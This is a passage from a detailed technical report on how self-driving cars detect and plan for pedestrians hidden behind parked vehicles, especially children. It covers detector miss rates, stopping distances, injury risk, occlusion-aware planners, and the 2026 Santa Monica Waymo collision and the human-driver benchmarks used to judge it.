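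Hüger explains that the chosen set contained more images in which the detector had found at least one person, a side effect of tagging images with the detector's own output. The very high miss rates come from a small network working on reduced images, so little can be inferred from them about a modern car. But the result clearly shows the risk of letting a detector select the images it is tested on.

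*Occlusion for Free* offers a partial remedy. It estimates a pedestrian's distance from a single camera in two ways and treats disagreement between the estimates as a sign that something hides part of the body. Given one heavily occluded pedestrian and one fully visible one, the method gives the occluded person the higher occlusion score about 91% of the time, counting only people the detector had found. With hand-drawn boxes for everybody, the figure was 89%. The method can therefore label occlusion well, but something else has to locate the person first.

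Crash records are a better basis for weights because they don't depend on the detector. In the example, a weight of five makes the heavily occluded group about a fifth of the total weight, close to the share of German pedestrian crashes in which someone crossed a car's straight path from behind an obstruction. The match is rough because those crashes reflect human drivers' mistakes and include people who were only slightly hidden, but it suggests that counting everyone equally understates the problem and that a weight of zero is indefensible. Developers have little room to manipulate the result if they fix the weights before the test and publish each group's unweighted miss rate alongside the weighted rate.

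### Children and adults

Detectors also miss children more often than adults, even when nothing hides them. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that detectors performed clearly worse on children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed measurements in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, testing eight detectors on images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and the American collection BDD100K. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements.

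On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant for all eight detectors, and in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. The average gaps between men and women and between people with lighter and darker skin were about 1 percentage point or less, and neither was significant. The most accurate detectors had the largest relative gaps between children and adults. Cascade R-CNN missed 26.6% of children and 5.1% of adults, so its miss rate was about five times as high for children.

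At night, the average miss rates rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults. The night figure for children is much less certain, because the published percentages imply that it is based on only 71 children. The full set of images included 591 children and 19,524 adults.

Everyone in this comparison was at least 50 pixels tall, with little or no occlusion. The gap therefore appears among people who should be relatively easy to detect, and we can't infer from it how often the detectors would miss a heavily occluded child. Multiplying the child gap by the occlusion gap would be a guess, because the two may partly share a cause.

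Li and colleagues think detectors probably miss children more often than adults because children are smaller. Children take up fewer pixels, and the people detectors miss also tend to be small in the image. If size is the whole explanation, the gap should shrink when the child is close to the car, since a child 12 metres away is taller in the image than an adult at 30 metres. But fewer than 3% of the labelled people were children, and if training images are similarly unbalanced, detectors may have been trained on too few of them. Comparing children and adults of the same height in pixels would help to separate these explanations. More training images of children could correct a shortage of examples, but a lack of pixels calls for a sharper camera or another sensor.

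The absolute miss rates should also be read with caution. The four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians, out of the eight tested, missed 34% to 45% of adults, far more than their usual benchmark scores would suggest. They may have performed poorly on night scenes and in unfamiliar cities. The gap between children and adults is better supported than either miss rate alone because it appeared in nearly every combination tested.

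### What camera benchmarks cannot show about commercial cars

All these tests use single images from one camera. A driverless taxi usually has several cameras as well as lidar and radar, and its sensors capture a pedestrian many times, though some misses persist from one image to the next. The benchmarks also test published research models, while a company may have trained its own network on far more driving data, including many recordings from the streets where its cars operate. So a score of 25% for heavy occlusion doesn't imply that a commercial car fails to detect a quarter of the people who step out from behind vans.

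Other limitations make the benchmarks too optimistic. Their scores often exclude people who are more than 80% hidden, and no image set can include someone who was completely hidden from the camera. The scores, such as the log-average miss rate, also don't measure how long detection takes. On the same graphics card, Khan and colleagues' detector took 0.18 seconds per image, while an older one called Pedestron took 0.73 seconds. A car moving at 40 km/h travels about 2 metres in the shorter time and 8 metres in the longer one, a difference that could determine whether it stops before hitting a child.

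The benchmarks are good evidence that occlusion remains a serious weakness of camera detectors and that a headline score is a poor measure of it. They can't provide the failure rate required for a particular car's safety case, but a company could measure that from its own recordings. Once a pedestrian has fully emerged from behind a parked vehicle, an analyst can go back through the earlier images to find when any part of the pedestrian first became visible, then time the delay until the car's first stable detection. The analyst can do this separately for children and adults.

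## Whether driving more slowly can make up for what is not seen

A slower car covers less ground while its software recognises a pedestrian, and then needs less room to brake. A developer can therefore make up for some late detections, and for some pedestrians hidden from every sensor, by having the car drive more slowly near anything that blocks its view.

### Speed, stopping distance and injury

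A car that travels at speed v, takes t seconds to start braking and then slows at a constant rate a needs

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

The delay t covers detection, tracking and brake response. The table uses a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking on a dry road (8 m/s²). It also shows how fast the car is still moving if it reaches a pedestrian 0.6 seconds after she comes into view, which leaves 0.3 seconds for braking.

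| Approach speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact | Risk of serious injury, aged 16 or over | Risk of serious injury, child |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 km/h | 3.6 m | 11 km/h | 3% | 4% |
| 30 km/h | 6.8 m | 21 km/h | 8% | 10% |
| 50 km/h | 16.2 m | 41 km/h | 35% | 48% |

A serious injury here is one that is fatal or scores at least 3 on the six-point scale crash researchers use. The figures for people aged 16 or over come from a formula in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025), applied to a person and a vehicle that are average for the paper's 202 American crashes. The figures for children come from a formula in *Development of an Injury Risk Curve for Child Pedestrians in the U.S* (Haus and Gabler, 2019), applied to a child 138 cm tall, about the height of a ten-year-old.

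The gap between 35% and 48% is weak evidence that children are more fragile. The child curve is based on 93 crashes from the 1990s, only 23 of which caused serious injuries, and Haus and Gabler found no significant difference between such a child and a 30-year-old. But *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, a much larger German study by Schubert, Babisch and colleagues, examined 3,112 people struck by passenger vehicles and found that children were at higher risk of injury than young adults.

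The 4% in the top row may be too low for small children. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* reports tests with mobility devices and service robots in which an impact at 11 km/h could fracture a child's skull, with a 5% to 50% chance of serious injury. A car has a different shape, so those figures don't apply directly, but they are a reason not to treat 11 km/h as harmless.

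In this encounter, braking removes 8.6 km/h whatever the approach speed, so any further reduction in impact speed has to come from approaching more slowly. Most of the benefit comes from slowing from 50 to 30 km/h, which lowers the child's risk by 38 percentage points. Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h lowers it by another 6. Researchers often call an impact speed safe if the risk of serious injury is at most 10%. Monfort and Mueller put that speed at 24 km/h, and Autoliv, a maker of car safety equipment, puts it at 25 km/h based on German crashes. Vehicle height matters less at such speeds than at higher ones. According to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), when the impact speed increases from 15 to 35 mph (24 to 56 km/h), the risk rises from 9% to 52% with a typical car and from 11% to 91% with a typical pickup.

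The table understates the benefit of slowing down because it puts the slower cars closer to the pedestrian, since in 0.6 seconds the fastest car travels 8 metres and the slowest only 3. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of each car, the cars travelling at 20 and 30 km/h stop in time, while the car travelling at 50 km/h still hits her at 41 km/h.

### Planning for someone who may not be there

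To slow down in the right places, the planner (the software that chooses the car's path and speed) needs a rule for people it has no evidence of. A common rule places a hypothetical pedestrian at the edge of each hidden area, at the point nearest the car's path, and limits how fast that person could move. The planner then searches for a speed and a sideways gap that would let the car stop if the pedestrian were real.

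Graubohm and colleagues express this as two conditions. Let d be the distance from the hidden spot to the car's path and u the pedestrian's assumed speed, so she needs d/u seconds to reach that path. If the car will have passed by then, it needs no special speed limit. She could still run into its side, but that could happen even if the car were stationary. If the car is farther back, it must be going slowly enough to stop before it reaches her.

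The hardest case is a car that would arrive at the same moment as the pedestrian. At a steady speed v it is then v × d/u metres away, and its stopping distance must not exceed that. Dividing through by v gives a simplified version of their limit:

v ≤ 2a × (d/u − t)

With the same brakes and delay as before, the highest safe speeds are as follows.

| Distance from hidden spot to car's path | Person walking at 1.6 m/s | Child running at 3.94 m/s |
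|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 m | 19 km/h | none |
| 1.5 m | 37 km/h | 5 km/h |
| 2 m | 55 km/h | 12 km/h |
| 3 m | 91 km/h | 27 km/h |

A running child covers one metre in a quarter of a second, before the car has begun to brake, so no steady speed is low enough. But an extra metre of space raises the safe speed by 36 km/h for the walker and 15 km/h for the runner. Moving over is therefore often a better precaution than slowing down, although a car can't do so on a narrow street with oncoming traffic. Graubohm and colleagues cite earlier work in which sideways distance is considered the most important precaution.

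Slow detection enters the formula through t. Each extra tenth of a second lowers the safe speed by nearly 6 km/h, whatever the gap. If the detector needs another half-second to recognise a walking child who starts two metres from the car's path, the safe speed falls from 55 to 26 km/h. A developer who knows that its detector is slow with people behind bonnets can compensate by limiting the car to 26 km/h past parked cars, provided that the extra delay never exceeds half a second.

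### Worst-case assumptions and the crawl

Graubohm and colleagues simulated their calculated speed limit with assumptions they considered moderate: a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a one-second reaction time and braking at 6.5 m/s². The reaction time is long because it covers every step from sensing to braking, as well as the time a car takes to adjust to a new speed limit. In the simulation, the car passed one metre from a large camper van on a road with a 50 km/h limit. The calculated limit began to slow the car about 20 metres before the van and briefly fell below 1 m/s, slower than walking pace.

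The harder scenario had a 30 km/h limit and three parked camper vans. Oncoming traffic forced the car to pass the vans with only 32.5 cm of clearance.

| | No allowance for hidden people | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average speed past the vans | 30 km/h | 10 km/h | 2 km/h |
| Time for the whole stretch | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

The extreme version combined very slow reactions, black ice and pedestrians who sprint. But the middle column is more troubling because the car braked very uncomfortably, almost to a standstill, at each van and would still have hit a child who ran. It also could not handle a child jumping out of a parked vehicle. The vans made the task unusually hard because no sensor could see over them, whereas a lidar on the roof can often see over an ordinary car.

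Running children make the problem much worse. Suppose a car drives 500 metres along a continuous line of parked cars, with 1.5 metres between its path and the nearest spot it cannot see. At 30 km/h this takes one minute. At 5 km/h, the limit if a child might run out, it takes about six and a half minutes. On a street with half a metre less space, the rule would forbid driving altogether.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules associated with the company Mobileye, is meant to avoid this result by defining when a car is to blame. According to Graubohm and colleagues, a car that hits a pedestrian emerging from a hidden area is not to blame if it stopped accelerating as soon as it could see her and its average speed from then until the collision was lower than hers.

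Meeting the second condition can require a very low approach speed. In an encounter lasting 0.6 seconds, a car with the brakes and delay used above averages only 0.6 m/s less than its approach speed. It would have to approach at about 7 km/h to keep its average below the 1.4 m/s of a walking child. If the child runs at 3.94 m/s, the car may approach at 16 km/h, hit her and still be free of blame. The rule may be a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it is a poor guide to preventing injuries because it allows a higher speed when the car has less chance to stop.

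Mobileye's documents reject the assumption that pedestrians move as fast as a human body can, because cars would then have to drive below 1 m/s even five metres from parked cars. Graubohm and colleagues point out that the documents do not disclose the assumptions behind the two conditions or the remaining risk. They also cite IEEE 2846, an engineering standard on assumptions in safety models for automated driving, which stresses the need to consider how other road users might behave. Developers using Mobileye's documents or IEEE 2846 still have to decide how fast an unseen child might run.

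### Weighing how likely a hidden pedestrian is

A worst-case planner treats every parked car alike, although very few of them hide a child who is about to run out. Suppose that slowing from 30 to 15 km/h past one parked car adds 0.7 seconds to the trip and would prevent a collision if a child did run out. If a child runs out from behind one parked car in 10 million, the fleet adds about 2,000 hours of travel time for each collision it prevents. If the rate is one in 100,000, perhaps outside a school at closing time, it adds about 20 hours. The probabilities are invented, but they show why many researchers make how much the car slows down depend on the place.

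Schratter and colleagues built a planner of this kind. It keeps a probability for each place where a pedestrian might be, then chooses the acceleration with the best expected balance between avoiding collisions and maintaining speed. They tested it in simulation on standard crossing scenarios in which a hidden child walks out at 5 km/h.

| System | Collisions | Emergency stops | Average speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
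| Emergency braking only | 3 | 24 | 43.5 km/h |
| Cautious planner only | 0 | 0 | 30.2 km/h |
| Both together | 0 | 4 | 32.7 km/h |

The combined system could drive slightly faster because its emergency braking could reach 10 m/s², while the planner was limited to 4 m/s². The zero collision counts should be given somewhat less weight because the researchers tried many settings on these same scenarios, then picked the ones that gave no collisions and the highest speed. They also found that the assumed chance of a pedestrian appearing strongly affected both collisions and speed.

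Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a planner on much more difficult pedestrians. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions both to reach its goal and to learn about its surroundings. Here that can mean steering outwards to see past an obstacle. Two additions make the planner more cautious. It does not lower its estimate of the chance that somebody is hidden merely because nobody has appeared yet, and it plans for a few unlikely pedestrian movements, such as a sudden sprint or a turn back.

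In the simulation, a car approached a 10-metre obstacle at 36 km/h and a pedestrian came out from behind it in one of five ways, which included hesitating, stopping in the road and rushing out. Over 600 runs, the car collided in 5.3% when it used the planner, compared with 41.3% when it always slowed to a fixed low speed near the obstacle and 82.2% when it reacted only to visible people.

Part of that advantage came from taking longer, as the results for different assumptions show. The times cover only runs without a collision.

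| Assumed chance that somebody is hidden | Runs with a collision | Average time to pass |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 20% | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 40% | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 80% | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The active-inference planner and the car with the fixed rule both took 7.8 seconds on average, but the planner collided in 12.0% of runs, compared with 41.3% for the fixed rule. However, somebody entered the road in all five test behaviours, which makes it look right to assume a high chance of a hidden pedestrian. The results don't show how much time the planner would waste on real streets, where nearly every parked van hides nobody. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method, unlike a worst-case calculation, provides no guarantees.

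*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its planner drives for the likely case but recalculates every 0.2 seconds and always keeps full braking available as a fallback against the worst case it assumes for a hidden road user. In simulation, the car slowed before the crest of a hill and stopped in time for a stationary vehicle on the other side. A stationary vehicle is an easy test in one respect, because stopping for it does not depend on a guess about how fast it will enter the road.

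### Who should choose the assumption

All these methods assume a speed for the hidden pedestrian, and if that speed is a walking pace, the car is not prepared for people who run. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, a study of American crashes from 2016 to 2020, found that crashes in which a pedestrian darts into the road are a particular hazard for the youngest pedestrians. Official braking tests also use a child dummy that walks.

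In some planners, the assumed pedestrian speed is only implied by thousands of training scenes, which makes it much harder for an outsider to check than a speed written into a formula. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a way to teach caution to a driving model, a neural network that turns images and language into driving actions. The training scenes come in pairs. A pedestrian steps out from a hidden area in one scene but not in the other, and the example drive slows down identically in both until the pedestrian appears. This is a sensible way to teach the network to respond to the blocked view itself. But the pedestrians' listed speeds range from 1.27 to 2.80 m/s, so the examples don't include a child running at 3.94 m/s.

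Graubohm and colleagues want a public debate rather than a decision by developers alone. They point out that traffic law already makes some of these assumptions. German law lets drivers trust adults on the pavement not to run into the road, but not children. Yet even careful drivers seldom slow to a crawl beside parked cars.

Developers have to supply part of the answer, since only they can measure how quickly their cars react and brake. Researchers can measure how fast children run and how often they emerge from behind obstacles. Someone must also judge how much extra travel time the public will accept to protect the fastest children, and a company that earns more from faster trips is poorly suited to make that judgement. A regulator could publish the pedestrian speed to assume for each type of street and let developers choose how their cars allow for it. Cars with quicker detectors or better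 sensors could then drive faster under the same assumption.

### Radar and a quarter of a second

Better sensors can reduce the conflict by giving the car more time. In *Detecting Darting Out Pedestrians With Occlusion Aware Sensor Fusion*, Palffy, Kooij and Gavrila (2023) repeated their earlier radar experiment with 501 recordings of people behind parked vehicles, up from 83. They also improved the software, which now follows the outline of each parked vehicle to work out how much of a person should be visible above it. It accepts a small visible patch as a pedestrian if it fits that estimate. For radar, it checks whether the measured speed matches a person's movement.

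The system reached 50% confidence that a pedestrian was present 0.26 seconds earlier, on average, than a camera alone. Combining the sensors without information about hidden areas gained only about 0.11 seconds, so more than half of the improvement came from accounting for those areas. The gain was 0.30 seconds behind cars and 0.12 seconds behind vans, possibly because radar signals have more difficulty passing under a longer vehicle. They cannot pass under a wall at all, because it has no gap beneath it.

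If the car used the full 0.26 seconds for hard braking, it would lose another 7.5 km/h before impact. In the encounter at 50 km/h, the impact speed would fall from 41 to 34 km/h and the child's risk of serious injury from 48% to about 30%. That is a large benefit from an inexpensive sensor, though a developer might not want to brake hard at 50% confidence. Easing off the accelerator at that point would be more acceptable but would reduce the impact speed by less.

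The average also does not show the failures. The combined system gained some time in about 68% of the dangerous recordings and none in the rest. The researchers added scenes in which the pedestrian stayed behind the vehicle, and the estimated danger rose only slightly as the car passed. This is a useful check on false alarms, although a person was still present, as in the earlier experiment.

### Misses that caution cannot cover

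Driving more slowly helps most when a pedestrian is fully hidden, because the planner can respond to the blocked view. It can also compensate for a detector that is consistently a little late. It helps much less when a pedestrian is visible but the detector misses them, and it can even stop helping just as that pedestrian comes into view.

Suppose the car's planning software estimates a 20% chance that a child is standing between two parked cars. Her head then appears above a bonnet, but the detector reports nothing. If the software uses a miss rate of only 1% for visible people, one image without a detection lowers its estimate to about 0.25%, and the car speeds up towards her. If it uses a miss rate of 40%, which is more realistic for a heavily occluded person, the estimate falls only to 9%.

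Five empty images would still bring that estimate down to 0.3% if the software treated the misses as independent. If it allowed for the detector never finding one child in ten, the estimate would not fall below about 2.4%, however many empty images it received. The safeguard in Chen and colleagues' planner doesn't solve this problem, because it preserves the estimate only while the suspected spot is out of view. Once the software classifies the spot as visible, it treats the lack of a detection as evidence that nobody is there.

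A planner therefore needs data on how often its detector misses heavily occluded people, and for how long. An average miss rate would lead it to underestimate the risk beside parked cars. This gives developers a practical reason to measure that group separately, even if they see no need for a separate pass mark.

A car that has already slowed for parked vans does less harm if its detector misses a pedestrian entirely. A child hit at 20 km/h, without braking, has about a 9% risk of serious injury, compared with 70% at 50 km/h. Slowing for obstructions does not protect a person the detector misses on an open stretch of road, because nothing there blocks the view and so the planner does not slow the car. Only a lower speed everywhere, or another sensor or monitor that detects the person, would help.

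## What a careful human driver would have done

Most planners that slow down for unseen people have been tested only in simulation. On 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl who had come out from between stopped vehicles near a school. She had minor injuries. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit her at a much higher speed. Its critics say a careful driver would have slowed down before she appeared.

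### The Santa Monica collision

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates major transport accidents, published preliminary findings in March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the elementary school. It turned left and headed north at 17 mph (27 km/h) in daylight on a dry road. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at the corner. The girl got out of the last one through the right rear door, on the side facing away from the Waymo car, then crossed quickly through the gap between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead of it.

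The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She had come from the left, so she had already crossed most of the car's width. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911. She did not need an ambulance.

The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph (40 km/h), but a 15 mph (24 km/h) zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car had probably been speeding moments before. That is possible, but the published facts don't show it. A car that left the zone at exactly 15 mph could have accelerated gently, at about 1 m/s², and reached 17 mph before the girl came into view. Neither Waymo nor the investigators have published the car's speed record, which would settle the point.

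Other accounts differ on details. Police put the time at about 7:40 a.m., not 8:30, and reported no injuries, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*. They also said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's own investigation, lists other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and describes her running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference affects how much warning a driver had, because double-parked cars outside a school in the morning strongly suggest that children are getting out, whereas queues at stop signs are common. Still, this queue was beside a school at drop-off time, and the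 Waymo had just come from the school entrance.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including their speed, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

Neither agency has published a final finding. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (November 2026) mentions NHTSA's investigation but reports no outcome. That article covers a separate inquiry into Waymo cars that passed school buses that had their red lights flashing, mostly after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

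### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. It also cites the company's "peer-reviewed model", in which a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The lower speed matters because, on the child injury curve by Haus and Gabler, the risk of serious injury is roughly 3% at 6 mph and 11% at 14 mph.

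Waymo doesn't name the model in that statement, but the description fits NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON simulates a driver who is never drunk, sleepy or distracted. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* acknowledges that nobody drives that consistently.

Older rules of thumb assign drivers a fixed response time, such as 0.7 seconds for an event they expect and 1.5 seconds for a sudden intrusion. In NIEON, the response time depends on how the conflict develops. It is measured from when the driver is first surprised, which is when events begin to contradict what the driver expected. The driver responds faster when the surprise is sudden than when it is gradual.

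To apply this, Waymo's analysts define two beliefs for each type of conflict. For a child emerging from behind a vehicle, the first might be that the road will stay clear and the second that someone is entering it. Following set guidelines, the analysts mark by hand when the evidence against the first belief begins and when it is complete. A statistical model based on recorded crashes and near-crashes then converts that interval into a response time. NIEON uses a single value from the model, so it gives one impact speed rather than the range that different attentive people would produce.

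After the response time, the simulated driver brakes, or brakes and swerves. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, set the braking to build up at 30 m/s³ until it reaches 8.3 m/s². With those settings, slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 0.3 seconds, so the simulated driver in Santa Monica would have reached full braking just before hitting the girl.

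NIEON starts with the speed and path that Waymo's car already had before the conflict, so the 14 mph figure assumes a human driver who was also travelling at 17 mph. Scanlon and colleagues are open about the fact that NIEON tests only collision avoidance, which is urgent braking or steering once a conflict has begun. They distinguish this from conflict avoidance, which includes obeying the speed limit and "managing occlusions".

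Waymo simulated 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided 12 of the collisions and NIEON avoided 10. The software also reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. A difference of two collisions is small, and Waymo ran the test in its own simulator. An earlier Waymo study of the same crashes found that its software prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable ones without any urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing early for a car that was about to turn. NIEON leaves out this early caution, which by Waymo's own evidence accounts for much of the software's benefit.

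### Koopman's objection

Koopman objects to the 14 mph figure because of that omission. He would also judge the car on how cautiously it drove before the child was visible. He argues that a child appearing between vehicles at drop-off time is an ordinary event that a careful driver would anticipate. He accepts that such models are useful but says they can't show on their own that a car was driving without negligence.

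In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman says a careful and competent driver would have avoided a panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off, or by taking another route. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

Koopman wrote before the NTSB published its findings, and he assumed that the car had not adapted its driving, because Waymo had not said that it had. The NTSB's figures don't settle the question. The car was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. The software may have been limiting its speed because of the school, or the car may still have been accelerating after its turn and about to reach 25 mph.

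Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants Waymo to release its video of the incident. In the Axios article, she says it would provide context, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. An open car door or a head moving behind a bonnet would have given a driver, or a roof-mounted sensor, some warning. The Robot Report says the 14 mph figure is difficult to verify without the video. The video would help outsiders check it by letting them judge when an attentive driver would first have been surprised.

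### What a slightly lower speed would have changed

The published speeds are enough for a rough check. Since braking distance grows with the square of speed, slowing from 17 to 6 mph uses

17² − 6² = 253 units

of distance, while stopping completely from 15 mph uses 15² = 225. A car that first detected the girl from the same distance, after the same delay and with the same braking, would therefore have stopped before reaching her if it had been travelling at 15 mph. It would also have covered a little less ground before the brakes took effect. If the car had kept to the limit of the zone it had left 12 metres earlier, it probably wouldn't have touched her. The result is the same if the brakes build up gradually, as they do in NIEON.

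The difference between the two impact speeds also shows how much faster the car reacted than the simulated person. If both approach at speed v and brake at the same rate a,

extra reaction time = (14² − 6²) / (2a × v)

with all speeds converted to metres per second. At 8 m/s² this gives 0.26 seconds. With weaker braking of 6 m/s² it would be 0.35 seconds. Waymo's claimed advantage therefore depends on a fraction of a second, and the choice of when surprise begins can change it noticeably. If an analyst marked that moment 0.1 seconds earlier and the driver responded correspondingly sooner, the human impact speed would fall from 14 to about 12 mph.

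The table extends the calculation to other approach speeds, on the assumption that the car takes 0.3 seconds to start braking, the human driver takes 0.56 seconds, and both then brake at 8 m/s². The published speeds then imply that the girl came into view about 5.4 metres ahead. The impact speeds also depend on the assumption that she would still have been in the car's path, although she had almost crossed it.

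| Approach speed | Impact speed with the car's reactions | Impact speed with the person's reactions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 mph | stops | stops |
| 15 mph | stops | 10 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |

Waymo can fairly claim that an attentive person driving at the same speed would probably have hit the girl harder. A response time of 0.56 seconds is quick for a person, and anyone who took more than about 0.7 seconds would have hit her at the full 17 mph, before braking. A person driving at the legal limit of 25 mph would also have hit her before braking, with about a 45% risk of serious injury on the same child injury curve. Such speeds are realistic, since many human drivers don't follow the speed limit in school zones, unlike Waymo's cars, according to William Riggs of the University of San Francisco in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal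 Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

Koopman can fairly claim that slowing down beforehand would have been better protection than fast braking, since driving 2 mph slower would probably have prevented the collision. The 14 mph figure does not apply to a driver who had already slowed down. It's harder to show that a careful human would have avoided the girl, because a driver with human reactions would have needed to approach at about 13 mph, roughly half the posted limit and below the limit of the zone that had just ended. Some parents may well drive that slowly past a queue of cars outside a school, but nobody has published the speeds of human drivers on that street at that time of day. Measuring them would cost little, and we would learn more about careful driving from it than from another simulation of braking.

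The table also shows why a benchmark that includes caution need not hold a driverless car to a human's speed. Because the car reacts faster, it could have approached at about 16 mph and still stopped, compared with 13 mph for the person. It was travelling at 17 mph, slightly too fast to stop in time.

### The Reference Driver

Waymo and Delft University of Technology have since developed a more elaborate model of a human driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which Waymo calls the Reference Driver and presents as a benchmark for a careful and competent human.

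NIEON determines when a driver reacts and then applies a standard manoeuvre. The Reference Driver can revise its decisions as events unfold. Like the planner by Chen and colleagues, it uses active inference. It estimates the distance and speed of another vehicle from how large the vehicle looks and how quickly it appears to grow. It can't detect growth too slow for a person to notice.

The model then predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle. It gives more weight to paths that obey traffic rules, but reduces that weight once the vehicle starts breaking them. For each predicted path, it checks how well its current plan would satisfy a driver's preferences, which include avoiding a collision, keeping up speed, staying in lane and not braking harshly. The worse the plan looks, the faster surprise builds up. Once surprise passes a threshold, the model compares a limited number of new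 plans and adopts the best one.

In one simulated run, the model took 0.6 seconds to detect that the vehicle ahead had begun braking hard and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to change its plan. Moving its simulated foot to the brake took a further 0.2 seconds, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict. In the first, a vehicle ahead braked suddenly. The human data came from earlier experiments on response times and from recordings of traffic in the United States and Africa. Like people, the model generally responded sooner when following more closely and braked harder in more urgent situations.

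For the second, they used a driving-simulator experiment by Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, in which an oncoming vehicle steered into the participant's lane. Each of the three versions had 21 or 22 participants. Most people avoided the vehicle when it cut across sharply or only partly entered their lane, but most crashed when it came straight at them. The model reproduced this pattern, crashing in 82% of runs of the hardest version. That fell to 52% when the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans. It matched people's steering less well, starting to steer at least half a second too late when the vehicle only partly entered the lane.

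The third conflict was a stronger test because the researchers had adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two and did not change its settings for the third. In this conflict, from a Canadian simulator study, a vehicle turned right into the participant's path without giving way. The study used two versions of the conflict, with 26 first responses for each. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. It also crashed often in the version where most people crashed, although its reaction times varied less than theirs.

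These results support the Reference Driver as a model of how people respond to other vehicles in an emergency, but they offer less support for calling it careful and competent. The researchers compared it with simulator participants and recorded drivers in general, not a group chosen for careful driving. They also kept human limitations in the model. When they removed one of these, the gradual build-up of surprise, the model reacted faster than people and avoided every crash in the harder version of the third conflict. A driverless car can therefore beat this benchmark where most people crash and still do worse than its sensors and brakes allow.

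The published tests also don't cover a careful driver's behaviour before a hidden child appears. Waymo says the Reference Driver can model proactive avoidance, in which a driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. But each of the three tests involves one other vehicle and no pedestrians. Schumann and colleagues say the model still needs a way to represent how drivers notice movement across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street. They also leave reasoning about several hidden road users to future work.

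An earlier model from the same line of research does slow down for a possible hidden pedestrian. In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023), a simulated driver approaches a large parked vehicle at 10 m/s (22 mph). If the driver believes there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is behind it, the driver slows until able to see past the vehicle, then speeds up again. If the driver believes the chance is zero, the driver keeps the same speed. When the car can also move to the left, the driver gets a clear view about a second sooner. No pedestrian was present in any of these runs, so they demonstrate the principle but don't test how well it prevents collisions. Schumann and colleagues also say the model reacts too quickly to sudden events to represent a human in an emergency.

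Engström, O'Kelly and colleagues present caution around obstructions and responses to urgent conflicts as separate parts of one research programme in *Active inference as a general framework for modeling human driving behavior*. A benchmark that combined the two could start before the child appeared, as Koopman wants, and use its own approach speed instead of copying the car's. It would still need an estimate of how likely a child was to emerge. Waymo could get one by counting how often children cross between stopped vehicles in its recordings of school drop-offs.

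## How much evidence a rare failure requires

Nobody can work out a failure rate from the Santa Monica collision without knowing how many similar encounters ended safely. A clean record is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect luck. A car that hits a heavily occluded child in one encounter out of 50, on average, still has a 13% chance of getting through 100 such encounters without hitting anyone.

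### The rule of three

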